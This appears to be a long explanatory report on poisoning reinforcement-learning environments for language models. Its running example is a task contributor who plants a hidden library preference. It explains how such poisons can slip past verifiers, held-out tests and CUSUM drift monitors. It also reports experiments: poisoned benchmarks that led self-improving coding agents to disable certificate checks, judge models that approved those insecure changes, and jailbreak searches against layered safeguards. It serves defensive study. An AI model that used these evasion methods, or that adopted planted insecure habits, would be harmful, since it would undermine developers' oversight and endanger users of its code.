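A spam filter that suddenly makes eight times as many mistakes would alarm anyone with a trustworthy test set. The attacker in this experiment wanted those mistakes, but the contributor in the running example wants the model to stay as accurate as before, which makes the held-out checks much easier to pass.

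### Behavior that no check measures

The contributor's tests, the language-model judge and the held-out tests all try to measure whether a solution is correct. Write c(x, y) = 1 if solution *y* solves task *x*, and 0 otherwise. If every check measured this perfectly, each verdict would depend on the solution only through c:

Vⱼ(x, y) = gⱼ(c(x, y))

Suppose two solutions are both correct, but one uses library A and the other uses library B. Both have c = 1, so each check gives them the same result, however many checks there are. The developer could add a thousand date calculations to the test suite, covering leap years and time zones, and every correct solution that uses A would still pass.

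Additional correctness tests reject programs that are wrong in ways the earlier tests missed, and they would expose a payload that made the code fail. But even a perfect set of these tests would reject only incorrect programs, and the solutions the contributor wants are correct. The natural place for a payload is therefore in behavior that no check evaluates, where the feasible region, in optimization terms, is widest.

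In practice, a language model asked whether a solution does what the task requires may also respond to style, and may approve solutions that use one library more readily than those that use the other. This bias could help the developer by accident, but it could equally favor A.

Counting imports would distinguish the two solutions, but the developer would have to think of checking that property in advance. A coding solution has many other properties, such as how it handles errors and which default values it uses, and a contributor needs only one that the developer left out.

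Checking the reward has the same gap. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) studies an attacker who controls the simulator in which an agent trains, while the developer computes the rewards separately. It reports that its attack, Daze, planted a backdoor at least as well as traditional methods without altering or even observing any rewards. An audit of the reward function would therefore have found no tampering, though this was classical reinforcement learning with no language model.

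The drift monitor is the constraint most likely to limit the contributor, because it does not check correctness. The objective also limits the contributor. The poisoned tasks teach a preference only if library B fails on them, so the contributor needs a legitimate-looking reason for that failure.

### Making the search affordable

Testers can't do a full training run for every idea, so they replace most of these runs with substitutes that take less compute. The simplest is to train a small model on a fraction of the tasks. This solves the whole two-level problem at a smaller scale, and the main risk is that the developer's model will respond differently from the small one.

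An attack by Koh and colleagues suggests another way to reduce the tester's work. It first picks the weights the attacker wants the defender to end up with, which they call decoy parameters, and then looks for poisoned points that lead there. A tester of environments could work in the same order. Ordinary fine-tuning on a few thousand solutions that use library A quickly produces a model with the payload, and the tester can run the held-out checks and the drift monitor on it before designing any tasks. If none of them flags the model, then a model with the payload can pass them, though the tester still has to find 200 tasks that lead to it. A flag is less conclusive, since another model with the same preference might have drifted less.

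A feasibility probe goes further and tests a single step in the chain from poisoned task to changed behavior. GRPO offers an obvious one, since only groups with mixed results teach the model anything. Suppose that the model, before any training, picks library A with probability *p* on a task where only A works, and that it makes no other mistakes. A group of four attempts then contains both passes and failures with probability

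1 − p⁴ − (1 − p)⁴

With *p* = 0.5 this is 0.875, so the model would learn something from about 175 of the 200 tasks the first time it saw them. With *p* = 0.05 it is 0.19, or about 37 tasks, because the model hardly ever tries A. With *p* = 0.98 it is 0.08, or about 16 tasks, because the model already uses A almost every time. The tester can measure *p* by sampling a few solutions, without any training.

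Testers can turn such measurements into a search by using the loop that Nasr and colleagues found behind most adaptive attacks on language models. They call it PSSU, for "propose, score, select and update." In their search attack, a critic model gives each prompt a numerical score and written comments, and the program selects promising attempts from a database to guide the next proposal.

For the date libraries, one round might go as follows:

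1. *Propose* a dozen versions of the 200 tasks, which differ in how many involve dates and in how the repositories are set up.
2. *Score* each version with the cheap probes, then train a small model on the ones that do well and record its preference for A, its held-out results and its drift.
3. *Select* the versions that shift the preference most without breaking a constraint.
4. *Update* the designs in the light of what failed, and start again.

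The score works best if it shows how close a candidate came to triggering an alarm. If the tester knows that drift reached 60 percent of the threshold, they can try a stronger poison. They couldn't tell how much room was left if they knew only that no alarm sounded. In the spam experiments, the attacker could also move a point that broke a limit to the nearest permitted position. A coding task has no nearest permitted version, so the tester has to repair a task that breaks a limit by hand or throw it away.

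The score must also measure the right thing. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand to make sure none had merely exploited a flaw in the scoring. Even a marker payload can be miscounted, because a solution might import library A and never use it. The tester should therefore count only solutions that call the library.

### Poisoned benchmarks for agents that rewrite themselves

Roesner and Kohno give the most detailed public account of designing poisoned coding tasks, including the designs that failed. They targeted three research agents that repeatedly attempt a benchmark, examine the results and modify themselves to do better. Each agent changes only its scaffolding, meaning the instructions and software tools around its fixed language model. The attacker supplies only the benchmark, and wants the modified agent to write insecure code on neutral tasks that give it no reason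 to.

They began with five kinds of vulnerability and built a clean and a poisoned benchmark of five tasks for each. A full run of the first agent, the Darwin Gödel Machine, took roughly a thousand calls to the language model, so they used three cheaper probes to pick candidates. The first asked how often the unmodified agent wrote the vulnerability on poisoned and on clean tasks. For the second, they had the agent propose an improvement to itself 40 times and counted the proposals that contained the vulnerability. For the third, they took 24 such proposals and checked whether the agent really built what they described. With the model Qwen3.5-397B, the results were:

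| Vulnerability | On poisoned tasks | On clean tasks | In proposals | In finished tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing access check | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 40 | – |
| Running untrusted input as code | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 2 of 40 | – |
| Unchecked web redirects | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 2 of 40 | – |
| Disabled certificate check | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 40 | 22 of 24 |
| Hidden data-export option | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 9 of 40 | 6 of 24 |

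Three of the five failed at this stage for different reasons, and the same three failed with a second model, gpt-oss-120b. The agent with Qwen already left redirects unchecked on clean tasks, so poisoning could not introduce that behavior. For untrusted input, it wrote the vulnerable code on every poisoned task but tended to propose a safe version when asked to build a general tool.

The certificate benchmark looked weakest on the first probe but turned out to be the best of the five. Web browsers and other programs use certificates to confirm that they have reached the right server, and code that skips this check works normally until someone intercepts the connection. In the poisoned tasks, the test servers had certificates that an ordinary check rejects, so a solution could pass only by skipping the check. The unmodified agent usually failed these tasks, which left it room to improve, much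 as a group with mixed results gives GRPO something to reinforce.

Roesner and Kohno had hoped to use stealthier benchmarks that contained a vulnerability without requiring it, but their early experiments showed that the most effective benchmarks forced the agent to use it. For example, when the tests ignored the export option, no agent went on to write it in neutral tasks. When the tests required it, one of two runs with Qwen produced an agent that inserted it into 12 of 30 neutral solutions. The attack failed in the other runs, including those on the two other agents, which correctly worked out why they were failing the tests but never turned the fix into a general rule.

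At first, even the certificate benchmark did not work against the Darwin Gödel Machine. Its instructions were to look for general improvements and avoid solutions tied to particular tasks, and in preliminary experiments it never proposed the kind of code-writing tool the attack needed. To find out what was blocking the attack, the researchers removed those instructions and encouraged it to build reusable snippets. They acknowledge that a real attacker who controls only the benchmark could not have made this change.

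The other two agents were the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine. Neither needed its instructions changed, though in Hyperagents the researchers did fix a fault that let the model read the answers in the repository's history. They then gave each modified agent ten neutral tasks, three times each, with these results for the certificate benchmark:

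| Agent | Model | Insecure solutions in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered instructions | gpt-oss-120b | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered instructions | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30 |
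| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 |

Every control run on the clean version of the benchmark ended with no insecure solutions. The poison also affected larger tasks in which the web connection was incidental, such as installing a software package. On these, 10 to 15 of every 15 solutions were insecure but still completed the task.

Each row of the table rests on only one or two runs, so the 30 solutions are much weaker evidence than 30 independent trials would be. But the differences between rows suggest that testing with a substitute model can mislead. With Sonnet 4.5, the poison failed in one agent and worked in the two others. With gpt-oss-120b, in one of the two runs, the agent built a tool that wrote insecure code by default but never used it. A tester who had tried only that combination of model and agent would have concluded that the benchmark was harmless.

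SICA has a check like the second verifier in the running example. A committee of three language-model judges reviews every proposed change, but it let the insecure instructions through. In the runs with Qwen, all three judges endorsed skipping the certificate check everywhere. In the run with Sonnet, the agent called the practice a "security anti-pattern" and proposed a more cautious rule, but the committee only asked for simpler wording and the insecure rule stayed.

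Roesner and Kohno also tried adding a fourth judge, told to veto anything insecure. It approved the first change on the grounds that the setting was only a test, and half of the neutral solutions were then insecure. It rejected the next change, and all of the neutral solutions were then safe. This single experiment suggests that a judge looking for the right property can help but may still approve an insecure change under pressure for a higher score.

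Removing the poisoned benchmark did not remove its effects. The researchers let one contaminated agent of each kind go on improving itself on other benchmarks, and then repeated the neutral tasks:

| Benchmark used afterwards | Darwin Gödel Machine, altered | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean version of the same tasks | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| General security benchmark, with a certificate task added | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
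| Benchmark designed against this poison | 8 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

The clean tasks did not penalize the insecure habit, so the agents had no pressure to drop it. The security benchmark tested certificates, but its task never mentioned a secure connection. The agent often passed because the wording did not trigger the habit, then went back to writing insecure code on the neutral tasks. Only a benchmark whose designers knew the poison and its trigger wording made much difference, and the insecure instruction disappeared completely only in Hyperagents.

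From these results, Roesner and Kohno listed conditions that were sufficient for success. The poisoned tasks forced the unwanted behavior, which caused no failures on ordinary tasks. The model already knew how to write the behavior but avoided it by default. The tasks also gave few clues about when the behavior was appropriate, so the agent applied it too widely. Using this list, they quickly designed two more benchmarks, which contaminated all three agents at least partly.

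The preference for library A meets most of these conditions, though the last is the most doubtful. If the repositories make it obvious that library B is missing, the model may sensibly learn to use whatever is installed, and would then have no preference when both libraries are available. Something similar happened with the export option, which the agents tended to treat as a local convention. Scores on the poisoned tasks could rise whether the model learned to prefer library A or just to use what is installed, so m counts only clean tasks.

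We can infer little about RLVR from how often the attack succeeded. In these experiments the agent wrote its new habit down as an instruction or a tool, and Roesner and Kohno expect that ordinary code review would have caught it. A preference spread over a model's weights can't be reviewed that way. But every task in their poisoned benchmarks carried the poison, compared with 2 percent in the running example. They call it an open question whether a diluted benchmark would still work.

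The attack on SICA's committee was also not adaptive. The researchers developed the benchmark on the Darwin Gödel Machine, which has no such committee, and the benchmark got past SICA's judges unchanged. A poison designed against those judges would have done at least as well.

### No published test of a full stack

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment in which testers fitted a poison to a complete stack of verifiers, held-out checks and drift monitors and then trained a language model on it with reinforcement learning. Several studies cover parts of the problem. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) attacks reinforcement-learning agents that learn a model of their surroundings, and considers two defenses, one that detects poisoned data and one that limits its effect during training, but it does not involve language models. The backdoor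 that Guo and colleagues planted works on language models in RLVR. It had almost no effect on performance during training, so a developer who watched only performance would have seen nothing unusual.

Koh and colleagues studied the setting closest to the formal problem, with explicit constraints and a limited share of poison, but their classifiers can be retrained in moments. Roesner and Kohno studied the setting closest to the environments that developers buy. Neither experiment included a monitor that compares the model with an earlier version, and neither shows how strong a preference 200 tasks in 10,000 could instil while all four checks were running.

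## How held-out checks and drift monitors fare against a patient attacker

A contributor who delivers tasks every few months has time to learn how a developer's checks respond. Each decision the developer bases on held-out tasks reveals something about those tasks, so they become less reliable with use. A drift monitor has to tolerate some change, and an attacker can stay within that tolerance for as long as training lasts.

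### What an accept-or-reject answer gives away

Suppose the developer holds out 1,000 coding tasks, drawn at random from the kind of work the model will do. After training the model on each new delivery, the developer tests it on all 1,000 tasks and accepts the delivery if the model solves enough of them. The contributor learns only whether the developer accepted the delivery.

The pass rate on these *n* tasks will differ a little from the true pass rate over all tasks of that kind. For a model fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a gap of *g* or more to 2·exp(−2ng²). With 1,000 tasks, the gap stays below about 0.04 with 95 percent probability.

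This calculation assumes that the held-out tasks had no influence on the model. That stops being true once the contributor changes a delivery in response to an earlier verdict, because the verdict depended on those tasks. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show how to extend the calculation by counting. After *k* yes-or-no answers, the contributor has seen one of at most 2ᵏ possible sequences of answers. Each sequence leads to one next delivery and so to one model, if we hold the random choices in training fixed. The chance that any of these models has a misleading pass rate is at most 2ᵏ times the chance for a single one. Setting 2ᵏ · 2·exp(−2ng²) equal to a small probability δ and solving for *g* gives

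g = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / (2n))

With *n* = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the gap grows as follows. The last column shows what the developer must require to be confident that the model truly solves 80 percent of tasks.

| Answers so far | Largest gap to allow for | Held-out pass rate to demand |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 84% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 87% |
| 100 | 0.19 | 99% |

The developer can therefore compensate for the leak by raising the passing threshold, but honest contributors will then fail more often. A model that truly solves 90 percent of tasks would usually pass after 10 answers and almost certainly fail after 100.

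The formula describes the worst case, and an actual attack comes reasonably close to it. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) studied machine-learning competitions in which entrants predict hidden labels and see their score on a public leaderboard. Their attacker submits *k* random lists of labels, keeps the lists that score at least half right, and takes a majority vote on each label. The surviving lists are, by luck, slightly better than chance on the leaderboard's labels, and the vote combines these small advantages. The final list beats chance on the leaderboard by an amount that grows as √(k/n), as the bound does, but it is no better than chance on other data.

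This attack uses only whether each score was above or below 50%, so yes-or-no answers would be enough. By a rough calculation, 100 submissions against 1,000 labels would inflate the final score by about 7 points, compared with the formula's maximum of 19.

An environment contributor would find this harder, because they don't choose the model's answer to each held-out task. They also get few results to learn from. Someone who delivers once a quarter has four after a year, which raises the gap only from 0.043 to 0.057.

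The developer's own engineers probably make the held-out tasks unreliable through repeated use much faster than an attacker does. Dwork and colleagues point out that people commonly reuse a held-out set to tune training settings, and they show that reuse can inflate scores without any attacker. They generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out ones, each with 10,000 random measurements and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50 percent. A simulated analyst kept the measurements that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, then combined the 500 strongest into a classifier. It scored over 63 percent on both sets.

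Likewise, a red team that refines a poison by trying each version against the real held-out tasks can no longer use them as an independent test, and may overestimate the poisoned model's capabilities. It needs a separate set of tasks for refining the poison.

### Rationing the answers

The simplest remedy is to reveal less each time. An exact score on 1,000 tasks has 1,001 possible values, or about ten bits of information, so ten exact scores can reveal as much as 100 yes-or-no answers. A mechanism called *The Generic Holdout* (2018) releases only yes-or-no answers. But an honest contributor whose delivery fails then can't tell whether it missed by one task or by 200.

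Rounding the score alone gives limited protection. Blum and Hardt prove that their attack still works when the host rounds scores to the nearest 1/√n, about 1.6 points for 4,000 labels. They call rounding and limits on resubmission, the usual protections in competitions, "poorly understood heuristics". Limiting submissions reduces *k*, but it also slows down everyone who uses the feedback to improve their tasks.

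Replacing the held-out tasks with new ones resets *k* to zero. At the prices Barber and Denain collected, 1,000 new tasks would cost between $200,000 and $2 million. The developer could instead start with about 6,900 tasks, which would keep the gap at 0.07 through 100 answers. The tasks have to be separate, because a hundred tests of the same program tend to pass or fail together and provide much less information than 100 independent observations.

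The developer can also limit the number of rejections, as in SparseValidate, a method from Dwork and colleagues in which the developer stops answering queries on the held-out set after a fixed number of failures. With a limit of five, there are about 79 million possible sequences of 100 answers instead of 2¹⁰⁰, and the gap falls from 0.19 to 0.10. But five honest failures would close the set to everybody, and a malicious contributor could close it deliberately by submitting five deliveries that are sure to fail.

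Their better-known method, Thresholdout, compares each result on the training data with the one on the held-out data. If the two roughly agree, the analyst sees only the training result. Otherwise, the analyst sees the held-out result with random noise added, and the disagreement counts toward a fixed limit. The noise ensures that no answer depends much on any single held-out example, a property called differential privacy, which limits how much even a clever series of questions can reveal about the held-out data. The number of questions can grow exponentially with *n*, as long as the number of disagreements grows no faster than *n*².

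In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout prevented the false result of 63 percent. In a second experiment, in which 20 of the measurements carried information, the analyst still found a good classifier. However, the researchers used less noise than their proof requires. Under the constants in their theorem, a developer would need about 1.4 million held-out tasks to get answers to 100 questions accurate to within 10 points, with a budget of one disagreement. At the scale on which developers buy environments, the method is promising in practice but offers no useful guarantee.

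The Ladder, Blum and Hardt's leaderboard algorithm, shows entrants a new score only when that score beats their previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. With a margin of 5 points, an entrant can see only about 20 improvements, however many submissions they make. For *k* submissions scored on *n* held-out examples, the error in the reported best score grows at most as the cube root of log(*kn*)/*n*, whereas on an ordinary leaderboard it can grow as √(*k*/*n*).

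A version that sets its own margin stayed close to the truth under the majority-vote attack, even after the researchers adapted the attack to it. They also replayed 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, and the ranking barely changed. A developer who copied the idea would tell contributors about a delivery only when it clearly improved the model, so a contributor who made a small but real improvement would hear nothing.

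The Ladder's guarantee also assumes that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of held-out examples needed for a given accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. If a contributor sold tasks through three vendors, the developer would need about three times as many held-out tasks for the same accuracy, and the contributor would get three independent chances to pass by luck.

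All these methods protect the accuracy of the pass rate. They depend on the held-out tasks staying secret, and they don't help against a payload that affects behavior the tasks don't measure.

### A running sum for small changes

A drift monitor can measure behavior such as the choice of library, but it has to distinguish a small, lasting change from noise. The usual tool for this is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which factories use to notice that a machine is gradually going out of adjustment. Maghsoodloo (2013), in *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts*, describes gradual shifts as its main use. The version for increases, defined in the manual of the statistics program JMP, starts from S₀ = 0 and updates the sum after each window of observations:

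Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − κ)

Here xₜ is the measurement in window *t*, μ is the reference level and κ is the slack, the excess that the test ignores. The monitor raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold *b*.

Suppose the developer samples 400 date-handling solutions in each window and measures the share that use library A. The reference share is 20 percent this time, instead of one half, which leaves more room for a slow rise. The slack is 2 points and the threshold is 10. This example favors the developer by assuming they have already guessed that library choice is worth measuring. The same test can track KL divergence or any other drift statistic.

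If the share jumps to 25 percent and stays there, the sum grows by 25 − 20 − 2 = 3 points per window. It reaches 3, 6, 9 and then 12, so the alarm sounds in the fourth window. If the poison holds the share at 21 percent, each window adds 21 − 20 − 2 = −1 on average, and the sum keeps falling back to zero. Chance moves the measured share by about 2 points from one window to the next, so a run of high readings could still set off the alarm, but by a standard approximation this would take several hundred windows on average.

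A one-point increase in the use of a date library may not matter much. But if the payload were code that leaked passwords, adding it to one solution in a hundred would be serious.

The developer can respond with a smaller slack. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the best choice as half the shift one wants to detect, here half a percentage point. The monitor would then detect a share of 21 percent after about 17 windows on average. But a model that stayed at exactly 20 percent would trigger a false alarm about once in 140 windows, compared with once in tens of thousands with the larger slack. A developer who tracks 50 habits this way would have to investigate a false alarm roughly every three windows.

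For this reason some practitioners prefer a larger slack. The manual for another program, SigmaXL, gives 0.5 standard deviations as typical but cites advice to use about 0.9, so that the alarm sounds only for shifts that matter in practice.

Larger samples can reduce both errors. With 6,400 solutions per window instead of 400, the noise falls from 2 points to half a point. The developer could then use a slack of half a point and a threshold of 2.5. These settings would detect a share of 21 percent in about six windows, with false alarms as rare as they were at first. This requires 16 times as much sampling in every window.

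### Fixed and sliding references

With a fixed reference, the monitor limits the total change. In the example, a share that stays much above 22 percent will eventually set off the alarm. An attacker who can control the timing can avoid this by making the change late in training, because the sum needs time to build up. If the sum is zero before the last window, the share in that window could reach 32 percent without pushing the sum past the threshold. The developer should therefore measure the finished model separately, on a larger sample.

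A fixed reference is hard to maintain because useful training also changes the model. Suppose library A is better for a new kind of task, and unpoisoned training raises its share to 26 percent. The sum then grows by 4 points per window, and the alarm sounds in the third window. A developer who gets many alarms like this will be tempted to update the reference as training proceeds.

If the reference is always the previous window's share, the monitor limits only how fast the share can change. If the share rises by one point per window, each new measurement is one point above the reference. That is less than the slack, so the average contribution to the sum is again −1. After 30 windows the share has risen from 20 to 50 percent, probably without triggering an alarm.

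Averaging the reference over more windows slows the attacker down. If the reference averages the last *w* windows, a steadily rising share exceeds it by (w + 1)/2 windows' worth of growth. To stay within the slack κ, the attacker can raise the share by at most 2κ/(w + 1) points per window. With ten windows and a slack of 2 points, the limit is about 0.36 points per window, or 11 points over 30 windows instead of 30 points. But a benign trend of half a point per window would then also set off the alarm.

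The contributor in the running example may not need to plan a slow rise in the preference. If the developer mixes the 200 poisoned tasks evenly among the 9,800 others, each training step contains only a few of them, so it is likely to build up gradually anyway. But the contributor has little control over the rate unless they can deliver more tasks while training continues.

A reference that is fixed within each training run can still slide across releases if the developer compares each new model with the previous release. A vendor who supplies tasks for several generations of models could then add a few points to the preference each time.

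A developer can keep both a sliding reference and a fixed one. The sliding reference catches sudden changes, while the fixed one, perhaps a model from several releases ago, shows how far the behavior has moved in total. The developer then has to explain every lasting difference from the old model, though most will not come from an attack. Comparison with a model trained without the contributor's tasks shows fairly well which differences come from those tasks, but each comparison requires an additional training run.

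### Detectors that learn from what they accept

Security researchers encountered the sliding-reference problem in detectors that monitor computer networks. Normal traffic changes over time, so operators regularly retrain these detectors on recent data, which lets an attacker influence what they learn. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) tested such poisoning on a detector that learns the main patterns of variation in normal traffic and flags whatever lies outside them. The SVD detector that Koh and colleagues later evaded works on the same principle. The attacker adds useless traffic along the route of a future attack until the detector treats variation there as normal.

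In early experiments with this kind of detector, the share of attacks it missed rose from 4 to 24 percent when the attacker added an average of 10 percent to the traffic on the affected links. In a slower version, the attacker increased the volume by 5 percent a week, and after three weeks an attack had a 50 percent chance of going undetected.

Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out when gradual poisoning succeeds and when it must fail. Their detector calculates the average of *n* stored data points, called the center, and flags any new point that lies farther from it than a fixed radius. Accepted points go into the average. The attacker knows everything about the detector and can add data but not change or delete any. The attacker wants to move the center until a malicious target point falls within the radius. The best strategy is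 to keep adding points at the edge of the accepted region, in the direction of the target.

How far this moves the center depends on what the detector remembers and on how much of the data comes from the attacker:

| Setting | Movement of the center after *i* poisoned points, in radii | Poisoned points needed to move it 3 radii, if *n* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Detector keeps all past data, attacker supplies all new data | At most ln(1 + i/n) | At least 19,000 |
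| Detector keeps only *n* points, attacker supplies all new data | i/n | 3,000 |
| Detector keeps only *n* points, attacker supplies a share ν of new data | On average never more than ν/(1 − ν) | Out of reach on average if ν is below 75% |

If the detector averages all past data, each poisoned point moves the center less than the one before, because the average covers more and more data. The detector then resembles a monitor with an almost fixed reference, and it adapts just as badly to legitimate changes in the data. If old data drop out of the average, every poisoned point moves the center by the same amount, and the attacker can move it as far as they like.

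In the third case, honest data limits the attack by pulling the center back. Suppose the center has moved by *D* radii. A poisoned point pushes it a further 1/n, while an honest point pulls it back by D/n on average. If the attacker supplies a fraction ν of the data, the two effects balance when ν = (1 − ν)D, so *D* settles at ν/(1 − ν). An attacker who supplies 5 percent of the data can therefore move the center by about 0.05 radii, even with unlimited time.

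Kloft and Laskov tested this on 2,950 real web requests and 20 kinds of attack. When the attacker controlled all the new data, getting an attack accepted required replacing no more than 35 percent of the detector's 250 stored points. When honest data kept arriving, the theory predicted that the attacker would need only 5.5 to 15.2 percent of the traffic, depending on the attack, because all 20 attacks lay just outside the accepted region. In simulation, an attack with a predicted minimum of 15.2 percent failed at 14 percent and succeeded at 16 percent.

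The pull of honest data weakens if the detector starts rejecting it, which can happen once the center has moved far enough. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule. If the share of honest points that the detector rejects goes above a ceiling α, the operator restores an earlier, safe version and switches learning off for a while. The limit on the attacker's progress then becomes

(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

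With ν at 2 percent and α at 0.5 percent, this is about 0.026 radii, compared with 0.020 when the detector accepts all honest data. They chose 0.5 percent because the normal rejection rate was 0.1 percent and a stricter ceiling would have caused needless alarms. Each alarm stops the detector from learning, which leaves it out of date. The operator also has to estimate the rejection rate reliably, for instance by holding back a day's data before training on it.

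The argument depends on honest data pulling the detector back towards its starting point, so it does not carry over to the date libraries. The 9,800 clean tasks don't pull the model back towards library B, because their tests accept correct solutions with either library. A small push from a contributor who poisons 2 percent of the tasks could therefore accumulate, much as in the second row of the table.

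GRPO commonly includes a KL penalty, which can counter slow drift by pulling the model back toward a reference model, provided the reference stays fixed. The penalty acts on all of the model's behavior, including habits that nobody thought to measure. It also resists the changes that the honest tasks are supposed to produce, so a penalty strong enough to stop a slow poisoning attack may also prevent much of the useful learning.

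## How much protection several checks give together

The contributor in the running example has to get past all four checks. If each check independently missed 10 percent of poisons, one poison in 10,000 would get through. Experiments on software and on jailbreak defenses suggest that developers shouldn't count on that much protection, because different checks often miss the same things.

### Multiplying the miss rates

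The usual argument for redundancy goes like this:

1. Each check misses only some poisons.
2. A poison that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next.
3. The share that gets past all the checks is therefore the product of their miss rates.

A developer can estimate each check's miss rate by testing that check alone. Multiplying these rates gives the correct combined miss rate only if the misses are independent, as the second premise assumes.

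For two checks with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the share of poisons that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. This follows from the definition of a correlation and involves no approximation. If both miss rates are 10 percent, it simplifies to 0.01 + 0.09ρ:

| Correlation ρ | Poisons that both checks miss | Share of one check's misses that the other catches |
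|---|---|---|
| −0.11 | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.6, a second check is still worth having, but it catches about a third of what the first misses, compared with nine tenths if the two were independent. A slightly negative correlation is better than independence, because each check then catches everything the other misses.

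A developer can't realistically confirm a figure like one in 10,000 by experiment. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the true rate was that low would take about 30,000 attempts, each with its own training run, even if no poison ever got through. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli similarly argue that when failures are extremely rare, experiments cannot justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently.

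### Programs written separately

Software engineers have relied on the same assumption in N-version programming, in which several people each write a program to the same specification and the majority answer is used. Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the project with each other, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a trusted version.

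Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. Given their individual failure rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests if their failures had been independent, but this happened on 1,255 tests. On two of those tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. The shared faults involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. They may have occurred because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, and the students did name similar parts as the most difficult.

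The experiment used one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience. Some proponents of N-version programming criticized the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. The original paper claims only that redundancy may give less reliability than independence would predict, not that redundancy is useless.

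Developers of training environments could easily repeat the mistake. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), language models have made code so cheap to write that people are again experimenting with many versions of the same program. A developer could have a language model write five extra test suites for every purchased task. But all five would be based on the same task statement, and if it doesn't mention libraries, probably none of them would check which library a solution uses.

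### When an attacker chooses the poisons

Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply this research to deliberate attacks, using detectors of network intrusions as their example. They describe claims of independent failure as "rarely (if ever) correct". Suppose checks A and B miss a particular poison *x* with probabilities θ_A(x) and θ_B(x), and that for any one poison the two misses are independent. Averaged over all poisons, the probability that both miss is

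Q_A · Q_B + cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where Q_A and Q_B are the average miss rates. The covariance is positive when the poisons that are hard for A to catch are also hard for B. Two checks can therefore have correlated misses even if neither influences the other.

For example, suppose a developer tests two correctness checks on a set of poisons. 90 percent of the poisons make the model write faulty code, and each check misses 5 percent of these. The rest only change which library the model uses, and each check misses 95 percent of those. Each check then has an average miss rate of 14 percent, and multiplying the two rates gives about 2 percent. But 9.25 percent of the poisons get past both checks, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between the checks' misses.

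A real attacker would do much better than that average. If the contributor submits only poisons that change the library, 90 percent get past both checks. Because attackers control the mix of attacks, Littlewood and Strigini recommend measuring a detector's performance separately for each category of attack.

They also distinguish several ways to make defenses different. Designers can keep the development teams apart or require them to use different methods. The best option, if designers know enough about the threats, is to make each defense strong against the attacks most likely to get past the others.

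In the example, the developer could replace one of the correctness checks with a program that counts imports. Suppose this program misses 95 percent of the poisons that cause faulty code but only 5 percent of those that change the library. On average it misses 86 percent of the collection, far more than the check it replaced. But the new pair misses only 4.75 percent of either type, so the contributor gains nothing by switching from one type to the other. The contributor could still choose a habit that neither check measures.

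Extra checks add little to an attacker's work if one discovery defeats them all. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of an attacker who wants to break into several servers. If each server has its own well-chosen password, the effort grows with the number of servers, but if they all share a software defect, breaking into the others after the first takes little more work. Two judges built on the same language model may well share weaknesses too, even if the developer gives them different instructions.

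### Seven safeguards around a language model

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, provide the most detailed measurements for language models, though they studied jailbreaks and not training. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model:

- two filters that look for unusual text in the prompt;
- two probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal activations;
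- a guard model, which is a separate language model that classifies requests and responses;
- a system prompt that encourages the model to refuse;
- an aggregator, which runs several slightly garbled copies of the prompt and goes with the majority response.

For each of 100 harmful requests, the researchers' main attack searched for a combination of stock sentences that would get the model to comply, taking into account the safeguard in place. They ran each search three times and had another language model judge whether each response was harmful.

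They measured three things that people often confuse: whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker writes a separate prompt for each safeguard, whether two safeguards fail on the same prompt, and how often an attack on the whole stack succeeds.

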